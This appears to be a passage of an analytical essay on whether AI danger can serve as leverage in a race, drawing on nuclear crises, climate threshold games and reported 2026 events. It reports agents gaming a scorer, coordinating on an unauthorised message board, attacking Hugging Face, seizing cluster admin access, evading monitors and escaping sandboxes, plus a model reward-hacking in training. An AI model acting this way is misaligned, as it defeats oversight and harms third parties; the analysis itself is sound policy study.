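*Today's AI Threat*, an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, makes the point with a different nuclear comparison. It responds to a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of leading figures in AI, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The essay argues that AI is better compared to nuclear winter than to the sudden effects of a nuclear attack. Nuclear winter is the uncertain chain of failures that could follow a nuclear war as smoke blocked sunlight and harvests failed.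 The essay's examples of disruption already under way are disinformation, political polarisation and mass-produced fake media.

Nuclear winter would begin with a war, which leaders in a crisis can fear and try to avoid. The disruptions in the essay have no such starting point. Kasirzadeh makes a closer nuclear comparison, likening accumulative AI risk to the steady build-up of nuclear weapons, in which each addition slightly raises the danger. Nuclear danger followed both patterns, growing slowly over decades and rising sharply during short crises. In 1962, 1969 and 1973, American leaders bid with the short-term danger, not with the slow growth of arsenals.

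### Experiments with a hidden threshold

Economists have used games about climate change to study how people respond to a disaster that lies beyond a threshold. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) found that fear of crossing a known threshold made cooperation almost certain, even when players were unsure how bad the disaster would be. Cooperation collapsed when they were unsure where the threshold lay.

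Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then measured how much uncertainty it takes. They put 500 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into groups of ten. Each student had €11 to buy poker chips, which stood for cuts in emissions. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip anyone bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few, each member lost €15 from a separate €20 that they could not spend on chips.

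When the threshold was 150 chips, the group did best by buying 150. A player who bought 15 of them would finish with €32.50, compared with €16 if nobody bought any. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150, while others knew only that it was equally likely to be anywhere in a range centred on 150.

The width of the range determines whether an extra chip is worth buying. Each of the expensive chips costs a net €0.95, since the buyer gets €0.05 back. If the range is 145 to 155, each extra chip within it cuts the chance of disaster by ten percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer. If the range is 140 to 160, an extra chip cuts the chance by only five points, which is worth €0.75, so a selfish player keeps the money. The players face a coordination game like the stag hunt when the range is narrower than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips, and a prisoner's dilemma when it is wider.

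The results followed this prediction closely:

| What players knew about the threshold | Groups out of ten that bought enough to be sure of safety | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

The six groups that fell short in the 145 to 155 version still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding disaster. In the version with the widest range, the best group cut the chance of disaster by only 7%.

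Conceding in an AI race is like buying a chip, because a party accepts a sure loss to reduce an uncertain danger. If a catastrophe could begin almost anywhere on the path to superintelligence, giving up one step removes very little of the danger, so the rival has little reason to offer much for it.

The effect is weaker when people play repeatedly. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, put 240 people in groups of six for a ten-round game. Each player started with $40 and lost 90% of their remaining money if the group contributed too little. Groups that knew the threshold was $120 had a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. Groups that knew only that it lay between $0 and $240 had a 42% chance, far better than the near-zero chance in the single-round game.

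### How far the game transfers

These games test whether people will pay to stay away from a hidden threshold. They don't test brinkmanship, because no player threatened to push the group over the threshold. They also differ from an AI race in ways that have opposing effects.

The players in the climate games stood to lose €15, which is trivial beside a catastrophe. If the loss were a hundred times larger and the chips cost the same, players should cooperate even when the range of possible thresholds is a hundred times wider. A government that believed AI could cause human extinction might therefore give up a great deal even if it had only a vague idea of where the danger began. But it would also have more to lose by holding back than the players did, since conceding in an AI race could let a rival win, and the players had no rival who profited from their defeat.

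They also knew that there was a threshold, what range it lay in and what they would lose by crossing it. An AI developer and its rival know none of this. Even in climate policy, critics doubt that the idea of a threshold motivates people. *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024), an article in Nature Climate Change, argues that tipping points are too uncertain and abstract to trigger action.

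These results are harder to reconcile with Schelling's theory, because his climbers do not know where they will slip either, and this uncertainty makes their threat believable. The difference is probably that Khrushchev could remove most of the danger with one decision, while a player who bought a chip in the 140 to 160 game removed a twentieth of it. The experiments are therefore good evidence against leverage when a concession removes only a small part of an ill-defined danger, and weak evidence otherwise.

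### When the danger grows too fast

AI danger might instead grow very quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems contribute to research that produces better AI systems, which then speed up the research further. People who want to race use this idea to argue that a small lead could soon become decisive.

An intelligence explosion would create a danger that rivals could hardly overlook, but it might not leave them enough time to bargain over it. Suppose the danger is 0.1% on the first day and doubles every day. The total danger reaches about 3% after five days, 6% after six and 12% after seven, passing B's limit on the sixth day and A's on the seventh. A therefore has about one day in which B wants to give way and A is still willing to hold out, compared with about five days when the danger was a steady 1% a day. If the danger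 doubled every hour, A would have about an hour.

Nalebuff's finding that the pace of a crisis does not matter assumes that both sides can quit in time. To quit, a government has to notice the danger, agree on a response and communicate it. It could do none of this in the fastest takeoff Bostrom described, which lasts minutes.

Miles Brundage, a contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describes a similar problem in military affairs. In what he calls a "flash war", automated systems on both sides respond to each other so quickly that they do great harm before any human can understand or stop it. He compares this with the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. He notes that leaders had some time to communicate and judge each other's intentions in the tensest Cold War crises, while in a flash war even a hotline might be too slow.

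Brundage says that AI could transform the strategic situation "within weeks or months". The Cold War superpowers, by contrast, had years to work out ideas such as mutually assured destruction. But weeks can be enough for a bargain, since Kennedy and Khrushchev reached theirs over the Cuban missile crisis in 13 days. A danger that grew over several weeks could give rivals something to bid with if they already had a way to talk and roughly agreed on what the danger was.

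### Is the slow period or the speed more dangerous?

Sarah Kreps and Brundage disagree about which pace of AI progress to fear. Kreps fears the ambiguous period before AGI, when states may assume the worst about each other. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks AGI could eventually reduce such misunderstandings by simulating how a sanction or a blockade would play out, which would bring the two sides' forecasts of a crisis closer together.

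Brundage thinks competition at this speed encourages companies and countries to neglect safety. When he wrote in 2025, outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks to examine a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. He accepts that companies had become more efficient at testing, but thinks competition explains part of the change. He also points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that allowed them to relax safeguards if competitors did.

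The answer depends mainly on how long AGI will take. Kreps assumes AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so acceleration could remove many years of ambiguity. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, little ambiguity is left to remove, and going faster would mostly shorten the time for testing.

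Kreps's argument depends on transparency as well as speed. She assumes that governments can follow one another's progress through published test results, computing power and similar signs. But she admits that a state that opened up while its rival stayed secret could put itself at a disadvantage, and that China might prefer secrecy. A race that became faster but no more transparent would have the dangers that worry both Kreps and Brundage. Brundage has the better evidence, because he can point to safety practices that have already changed, while the stabilising AGI that Kreps describes does not exist.

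Neither pace obviously helps a party use the danger as leverage. States in Kreps's long ambiguous period would have plenty of time to bargain, but little sign of when the danger was rising. Her precedent shows that crises can still occur then, because ambiguity makes each side unsure who would give way first. But in those crises, troops, ships and blockades marked each increase in danger.

### Could incidents or capability thresholds serve as steps?

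Visible events could provide the steps that latent danger lacks. A series of increasingly serious incidents, such as AI agents breaking out of their test environments, could convince a rival that the danger was rising. Companies also set thresholds for dangerous capabilities in advance, as OpenAI did with its "Critical" level for cyberattacks, so announcing that a model had crossed one would be a step everyone could see. As in the nuclear crises, neither the incidents nor the announcements would have to measure the danger accurately.

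Experiments give this idea some support. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier game in which groups were modestly more likely to reach the final target if they also had to reach an intermediate one halfway through. In their own game, some groups began with a threshold anywhere between $0 and $240 and then received an unexpected warning after the fifth round. When the warning narrowed the range to $108–$132, groups contributed much more in the second half. Their chance of avoiding disaster was 61%, compared with 42% for groups that got no warning, but this difference was not statistically significant, and there were only ten groups of each kind. A vaguer warning, which narrowed the range to $84–$156, made no reliable difference.

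An AI incident is more like the vague warning than the precise one, because it shows that something can go wrong but gives little indication of how close a catastrophe is. Capability thresholds are more precise, but there are few of them, and crossing one may reveal a large increase in danger that has already happened. Barrett and Dannenberg caution that early warnings of climate tipping points also tend to come late, when people have few options left.

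Another drawback of using incidents as steps is that a developer may learn from an accident and fix its cause, so a rival could become more frightened just as the danger was falling. After the Cuban missile crisis frightened both superpowers, they set up a hotline. A developer trying to use AI danger as leverage would need incidents that alarmed its rival without leading to repairs, and it would have to explain to its customers and regulators why it had made none.

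A warning can also show that the danger is closer than people thought. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, a follow-up with 750 people in groups of five, Hurlstone, White and Newell told some groups halfway through that the average contribution needed for safety had risen from 100 tokens to 150. These groups gave more than groups without a warning, but the researchers concluded that the increase might still not be enough for safety. The experiment also complicates the earlier findings, because at the lower threshold, groups unsure of its exact value contributed about as much as groups that knew it.

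People may do too little even when a warning is clear. In the 2025 game, the groups with the precise warning could have guaranteed their safety by contributing $132, or $22 per person. Most aimed for about $120, or $20 per person, which left an even chance of disaster. Only two of the ten groups paid the extra $2 per person.

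## Can the danger be withdrawn once the rival gives way?

A rival that can see the danger rising still needs a reason to think that giving way will lower it. A threat therefore needs an assurance, a stated or implied promise that the danger will end if the other side complies, and Nixon's madman act lacked one.

An assurance can also fail when the threatener is sincere, because the threatener may no longer be able to remove the danger.

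### How much danger a concession has to remove

Party B from the earlier example would gain 5 if A yielded and lose 95 in a disaster. Let *r* be the probability of disaster if B stands firm, and *m* the part of it that would remain even if B conceded and A then did all it could to end the danger. Standing firm is still worth (1 − *r*)*v* − *rd* to B. Conceding used to be worth zero, but it is now worth −*md*, because B still faces the leftover danger. B therefore concedes only if

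(*r* − *m*)*d* > (1 − *r*)*v*.

The left side is the expected harm that conceding prevents, and the right side is the chance of winning that B gives up.

Suppose *r* is 12%. If A can remove all of the danger, B avoids an expected loss of 0.12 × 95 = 11.4 by conceding and gives up an expected 0.88 × 5 = 4.4, so it concedes. If nine of the twelve percentage points are permanent, B still gives up 4.4 but avoids a loss of only 0.03 × 95 = 2.85, so it stands firm. B switches from conceding to standing firm when the permanent part, *m*, reaches about 7.4 points.

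The condition can also be written as *r* − *m* > (1 − *m*) × *v*/(*v* + *d*). B's old limit of 5% now applies, almost in full, to the danger that A can remove. When *m* is nine percentage points, B gives way only if the removable part exceeds 4.55 points. By the same formula, A, which would gain 10 and lose 90, has a limit of 9.1 removable points. A can therefore still outbid B, but only by adding removable danger to the permanent nine points, which both sides face whoever wins.

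B must also believe that A will keep its word, and it needs more confidence in this when A can remove less of the danger. If B thinks there is a probability *q* that A will really stand down, the condition becomes *q*(*r* − *m*)*d* > (1 − *r*)*v*. With *r* at 12% and no permanent danger, B concedes if it thinks A is at least 39% likely to stand down. If five of the twelve percentage points are permanent, the threshold rises to 66%.

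The formula treats *m* as fixed, but it may not be. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, and rejects the view that building it is a roll of dice with a set chance of disaster. If he is right, later safety research could reduce danger that seems permanent today. B would then be conceding in return for research that might fail.

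### AI moves from the most to the least reversible

| Move that raises the danger | How the developer could withdraw it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a risky training run | Pause it, or return to an earlier saved copy | What the staff learned from it |
| Giving people access to a dangerous model | Restrict or cut off access | Whatever users have already made with it, and any stolen copies |
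| Publishing a model's weights | It could not | Every copy and every modified version |
| Spreading a research insight | It could not | The knowledge, and every later model that uses it |
| Losing control of a system | Find it and shut it down, if that is still possible | Anything from nothing to the whole danger |

Training is the easiest to reverse. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was finding ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company threw away three days of training and resumed from a copy saved before the behavior began.

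A company that runs a model on its own computers can also change who uses it. OpenAI planned to release Astra with its most advanced hacking abilities open only to a small group of testers at first. OpenAI could later revoke that access, but not take back an attack program a tester had already written. Theft would be worse, because the developer would permanently lose control of the stolen copy.

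Open weights are a model's trained parameters, published for anyone to copy and run. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) write that once a developer has released a model this way, very little can stop it from spreading. Users can cheaply remove its safety features by training it further. By contrast, a state that helps another build nuclear weapons has to move reactors, fuel, centrifuges or scientists across borders, which others can notice fairly easily.

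Governments might still limit the harm from published models by controlling access to the advanced chips needed to run large ones. Klyman and Piliero name computing power as one part of AI that governments can control. But the publisher could not offer these limits as an assurance, because they would depend on governments and chip suppliers.

Publishing weights would also be an odd way to threaten a rival. The threat could influence the rival only until the developer carried it out, and carrying it out would give the rival a copy of the model.

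A better training method may be even harder to contain than a published model, because the model falls behind as better ones appear, while the method can improve every later model. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, point out that people can copy technical knowledge indefinitely, whereas nuclear technology depends on scarce materials found in few places. Governments could not make anyone forget nuclear secrets either, but nobody could use those secrets to build a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium. Horowitz and Kahn consider chips the closest equivalent to these materials in AI, but a poor one, because smugglers have taken advanced chips into China and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

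Loss of control varies the most in how easily the danger can be withdrawn. OpenAI contained the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, which ended that danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei fears that a more capable swarm could set up a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers that would be hard to clear. If that happened, the developer could no longer offer to remove the danger, so *m* would equal *r* in the formula and B would gain no safety by conceding.

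### What governments could call back in nuclear crises

American presidents mostly raised the danger of nuclear war with forces they could recall. In 1962 the ships enforcing the quarantine around Cuba could go home, and Soviet ships heading there could turn back, as several did. Nixon's bombers turned away from Soviet airspace in 1969, and the alert of October 1973 lasted only days. Some danger remained after each crisis because both sides kept their arsenals, but most of the danger the crisis had added went away.

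Some nuclear moves could not be reversed. A government can recall a bomber but not a ballistic missile in flight, and Moscow could not have called back the Soviet submarine B-59's nuclear torpedo if the captain had fired it. No order could undo the shooting down of the U-2 over Cuba, which killed its pilot. Leaders had strong reason to avoid such acts, because they would either start a nuclear war or be likely to cause one.

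Publishing a model or a research result is different, because companies do it as part of their normal business. Horowitz and Kahn note that companies have a commercial incentive to make their models widely available. Permanent danger from AI can therefore build up without a crisis or anyone deciding to make a threat.

### The pauses of 2026

Several pauses in 2026 tested how easily a developer can withdraw danger. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, then restarted it under stricter security rules. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. The new safeguards included monitoring its models, which OpenAI estimated took about 20% as much computing power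 as the work being monitored.

In September another research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Training restarted on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026) after an 11-day pause (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which the company then fixed.

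Anthropic paused less of its work. It stopped outside organisations from running hacking tests on its unreleased models, and for several weeks it paused the reinforcement learning it considered riskier. By 31 August the outside tests and most of the training had resumed, though some high-risk training was still on hold.

Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model, and Amodei set out the details on 30 November. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the start moved from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, so that the company could protect its weights better and improve the model's behaviour. Anthropic says it will wait longer if its safeguards are not ready. It is also trying out a 14-day wait between finishing a model that advances the state of the art and using that model for research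 on making the next one more capable. The wait delays the spread of what the new model makes possible, but does not undo it.

Developers can stop a training run quickly and restart it just as quickly. If B made a permanent concession in exchange for a pause, it might get a reduction in danger that A could reverse within two weeks.

A pause also reduces the danger after it ends only if the developer uses the time well. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He now believes an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. OpenAI's September pause was long enough to fix security flaws, a much smaller gain.

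Existing models stay in use during a pause. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary on Anthropic's delay, notes that the company released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, in the month pretraining was supposed to begin. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that after Amodei's September essay, Elon Musk commented that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. On that view, a pause removes the danger of the next training run but little of the danger that already exists.

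Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. It accepts that there was probably some delay, because Anthropic mentioned one of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. A rival government might find that legal risk less reassuring than an investor would.

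Evaluators working inside the company could check directly whether it had paused. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. Outside reviewers have not checked everything either. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that assess AI safety, reported in October 2026 that they had found a flaw in a pilot review of OpenAI earlier that year. Agents could have used it to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two reviewers had not verified this.

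### Did anyone trade a pause for a concession?

None of the companies appears to have offered any of these pauses in exchange for a rival's concession. OpenAI said in its August announcement that it wanted time to meet its own standards, and it asked nothing of its competitors. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had already committed it to pausing development if a model reached the Critical level. Anthropic distinguished between a company putting safety ahead of its own speed and an industry agreeing on a common pace, and it described its pauses as examples of the first.

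Anthropic came closest to a bargain with a conditional offer in June. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that the company expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner". Anthropic was asking its rivals for the same restraint it offered them, which is how players reach the better outcome in a stag hunt. A brinkman would have made its own work more dangerous, then demanded concessions from its rivals in return for making it safe again. Tech Trenches dismissed the June offer as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would refuse. Anthropic's later delay of its next model did not depend on what rivals did.

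Past promises to pause give a rival mixed evidence about how much to trust a new one. OpenAI paused in August, as its framework required. Anthropic had promised to stop training models that became too powerful for it to control, but withdrew that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A company can rewrite its own safety policy, so its promise assures a rival less than a treaty would.

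The pauses also suggest that a rival might not need to concede. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work when their own systems alarmed them, although no competitor had conceded anything. If B expects A to pause again, B can hold out until it does.

### Irreversible moves as commitments

One objection is that an irreversible move can be a very effective threat. A driver who throws out his steering wheel in a game of chicken wins because he cannot take it back. Similarly, a developer might gain leverage by making itself unable to stop.

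Throwing away the steering wheel works because it makes only the driver's decision irreversible. The other driver can still prevent the crash completely by swerving. In the formula, *m* is zero and *r* is 100%, so B concedes no matter how much it wants to win. When a developer publishes dangerous weights, the danger is irreversible too, because no concession by B will bring the weights back.

In Powell's auction, where the sides bid with risk, the advantage lies with the side willing to accept more of it. A commitment of this kind instead favors whoever makes it first and makes sure the other side knows. If two drivers in a game of chicken throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, neither can swerve and they crash.

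Publishing weights could still make a rival give way by shrinking what it stands to win. Suppose A released a model that cut the value of B's prize from 5 to 2. With *r* at 12%, of which nine points are permanent, conceding would still spare B 2.85, but B would now give up only 0.88 × 2 = 1.76, so it would concede. But the release would have worked by lowering the value of the market, and it would probably have reduced A's own prize too.

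Schelling's roulette box avoids the problem because it runs until the rival complies and then stops. An AI developer's options tend to lack one of these two features. It can halt its own training run at any time, so the rival may expect it to back down, but it cannot recall published weights even after the rival has complied. To imitate the box, the developer would have to give up its power to stop a dangerous run until the rival conceded, and then regain it immediately. None of the 2026 pauses worked this way, and a developer that tried it would also have to prevent its own government from shutting down the run.

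## Who controls escalation?

Nobody can offer to withdraw a danger without the authority and the means to do so. In nuclear crises, heads of state had both, because their orders reached ships and bombers through a military chain of command. Power over AI is more scattered, because company executives make most of the risky choices, governments may want the opposite of what the companies want, and AI systems sometimes act without orders from either.

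### How much control brinkmanship needs

The fifth condition is that a threatener can start and stop the danger but cannot guarantee that nothing will go wrong in between.

Party B from the earlier example has a limit of 5%. Suppose A's project has a 12% chance of a serious accident while B holds out. If A can catch 60% of accidents before they become disasters, the chance of disaster is 4.8%. That is below B's limit, so B keeps holding out.

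If A prevents none of the accidents, the earlier result holds, and B concedes as long as it thinks A is at least 39% likely to end the danger afterwards. If A prevents 40% of them, B faces a danger of only 7.2% and concedes only if it is at least 68% sure that A will end it. So the better A is at preventing accidents, the more reliably it must be able to end the danger for B to concede.

The range is narrow in practice because the discipline that lets an organisation stop on command also tends to help it prevent accidents.

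### Who held that control in nuclear crises

The American president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. In the War on the Rocks article *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) lists the checks on this power. Congress can impeach a president, the Twenty-Fifth Amendment provides a way to remove one who is unfit, and officers can refuse an order that breaks the laws of armed conflict. She accepts that it is legitimate to question how well these checks would work. Below the president, the armed forces must keep the weapons "safe, secure, and under positive control", which the Department of Defense calls surety.

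This arrangement roughly fits Schelling's theory. One person can start and end an alert, but he depends on a large organisation that does not always do what he expects. The president lost some control in all three crises described earlier. Aircraft strayed in 1962, commanders reshaped Nixon's orders in 1969, and officials ordered an alert in 1973 while Nixon reportedly slept.

In 1962, American officials planned an invasion of Cuba without fully understanding how many nuclear weapons Soviet forces had there, according to a September 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs, which Minval published in Russian translation. According to the essay, Washington and Moscow were one or two decisions away from nuclear war.

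Throughout, the president could still end the danger, and governments still want a person to have that power. Shanahan (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in November 2024 that AI must never replace human judgment in launching nuclear weapons. Their agreement did not settle who should decide how to develop AI itself.

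### Company heads in place of presidents

Gibbons compares the president's nuclear authority to the power of executives such as Altman and Amodei, who also make decisions that could eventually harm millions of people. She quotes a former colleague of Altman's who doubted that he should have "his finger on the button". But she argues that the checks on their power differ, because voters elect the president, while AI executives answer to investors and shareholders and seem to face few consequences when they depart from their companies' stated missions. In June 2026, Amodei called for the government to be able to stop the release of risky models.

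Commercial incentives work against surety. Armed forces guard nuclear weapons so that nobody else can use them, whereas AI companies make money by getting as many people as possible to use their models. According to the Foreign Affairs essay, these companies also move faster than governments can regulate them.

*The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the American government's investment in non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. Private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The companies also hold most of the knowledge of what the models can do, so a government may not see a breakthrough coming.

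Brinkmanship requires control over both the danger and the terms for ending it, and with AI different people hold these powers. Amodei can stop a training run at Anthropic, but he cannot sign a treaty or lift a sanction. Trump can do both, but he does not run the training, and he may learn that a project has become dangerous only when the company tells him. A president who wanted to use the danger of AI as leverage against China would have to get American companies to raise it and later to lower it.

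A company could still try the tactic on another company. Each controls its own projects, and the rival could offer a commercial concession without asking a government. But either company's government could step in before the bargain was complete.

Segal writes that the Communist Party is clearly in command in China, although the interests of the state and its technology companies do not always match. If he is right, Beijing can promise to stop a Chinese AI project more believably than Washington can promise to stop an American one. The same authority would make it harder for Beijing to claim that it could not control a reckless company.

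### When companies want to slow down and the president does not

Altman, Hassabis, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, indicated agreement with Amodei's 12 September 2026 call to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and that companies would need the government's help to coordinate internationally (Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026)).

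Trump refused, and over the next two days he called the warnings "a hoax" and claimed that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. According to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson also opposed a moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, told the companies they were free to slow down and should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He suspected that they were partly afraid of lawsuits over a damaging cyberattack.

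Sacks was right that a company can pause its own work, as OpenAI and Anthropic had already done that summer. But a company cannot make a foreign competitor pause, which is why Altman and Amodei wanted governments involved.

People who worry about nuclear command usually fear that subordinates will go further than their leader wants. With AI, the president wanted to go faster than some of the people building it. This disagreement makes it hard for a rival to judge American resolve. Executives who say they are frightened weaken any threat by the president to race on regardless, but if he ridicules their fears, he gives the rival a reason to doubt that the danger is real.

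The companies' conduct was mixed too. On 29 September OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. The same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A rival might reasonably conclude that the executives would keep racing whatever they said.

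Also on 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do during training and use, and keep them from hacking into systems in unintended ways
- a team inside the company that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses them
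- an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees all of this.

The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". It does not create a government-appointed auditor or a common way of testing models (Business Standard's *US AI accord*). The signatories said that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and that it might make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops (The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

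None of the accord's four layers commits a company to a slower pace or gives the president a way to stop a project. The accord could make accidents less likely, but it leaves the decision to stop with the companies. It therefore gives Washington no new power to halt American AI development in return for a Chinese concession.

### The Hugging Face incident

Even a company that wants to stop a danger has to know about it first. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed that finding out can take a long time when AI systems act without instructions.

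OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep apart from one another and off the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July.

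The agents were trying to pass the test. Of the tasks they discussed on the board, 93% came from the 22% of tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. METR found that the agents who set up and used the board had usually received tasks that were impossible as written. They looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

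According to METR, the agents were cheating rather than solving the task, though Gibbons treats their breakout as a sign that the task was possible after all. The agents gained nothing from cheating, because OpenAI's scorer did not run the check they were trying to defeat.

In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task, and they joined in anyway. They also developed a rough chain of command with no person in it. One agent assigned work to many others, and agents waited when another told them to hold.

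OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) sets out what the company knew and when:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet |
| 5 July | Security staff responded to an outage that agents had caused, without understanding its wider significance |
| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face |
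| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate, and it began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement |

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). By the time of the alert two days later, OpenAI's agents had also gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI afterwards quarantined the model that had driven the attack, delayed major training runs, and strengthened its monitoring and test isolation.

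The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. METR does not know why so many ended then, but OpenAI did not stop them in response to the attack, because it did not learn of the attack until a week later. If a rival had offered OpenAI a concession that weekend to call off its agents, the company would not have known about the attack it was being asked to stop.

For METR's account, two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they studied and could redact what they published. Their counts are approximate because they relied heavily on AI tools to read the enormous logs, and they said those tools were often unreliable. But METR and OpenAI agree on the main events.

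### Why an AI system is not a roulette wheel

Schelling's roulette wheel creates risk without any aim, as does a stray aircraft or a false alarm. Pauly and McDermott trace the element of chance to people, who do have aims. But an angry president or a nervous submarine captain also has reason to fear nuclear war, and can understand that the other side has given way.

Because the agents in July had an aim, even if only to pass a test, they adapted to attempts to contain them. OpenAI's repair of the system they had used to communicate also wiped the message board, but the agents had set up a new one by 8 July. OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment, meaning the match between what a system pursues and what its developers intend, as a failure of security (CyberScoop's *OpenAI*).

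Agents that communicate can also turn a small accident into a large one. Suppose 1,200 isolated agents each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way out. On average, about one will escape. If the first to escape can tell the others how, hundreds may follow. The chance of at least one escape is about 70% in both cases, but the outcome is much worse when the agents can communicate. Treating each agent as an independent risk would therefore underestimate the danger.

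The AI system is also not a party to the bargain, so when B gives way, A gets the concession but nothing changes for the system. In the earlier formula, *q* was the probability that A would stand down. With AI, *q* depends on both whether A would order the system to stop and whether the order would work. If B is 90% sure that A would try to stop a runaway system but only 40% sure that A could, *q* is 36%. B needs 39% to give way when the danger is 12%, so it stands firm even though it almost completely trusts A to try.

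Perhaps a more capable system could negotiate, since the July agents coordinated with one another, but it would then be a third party with its own demands. If two rivals both feared it, they would have a reason to work together, which would make it harder for either to use the danger against the other.

OpenAI's findings suggest that a developer can influence the size of the danger. Agents behaved worst when they had seemingly impossible tasks and a lot of computing effort to spend on them. A developer could raise the risk by creating these conditions, much as a government raises nuclear risk by putting more bombers on alert. But the developer would be less able than the government to predict what would happen next, or to be sure that it had found all the agents.

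### Could governments take control?

Governments could overcome some of these problems by taking charge of AI projects. Trump claimed in September to have "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies, and his administration had already used some of it against Anthropic, temporarily banning one of the company's advanced models. After Anthropic refused to drop its objections to military uses involving surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk, even though American forces were using its models in operations in Iran. Courts have since found the Pentagon's action unlawful, according to Gibbons.

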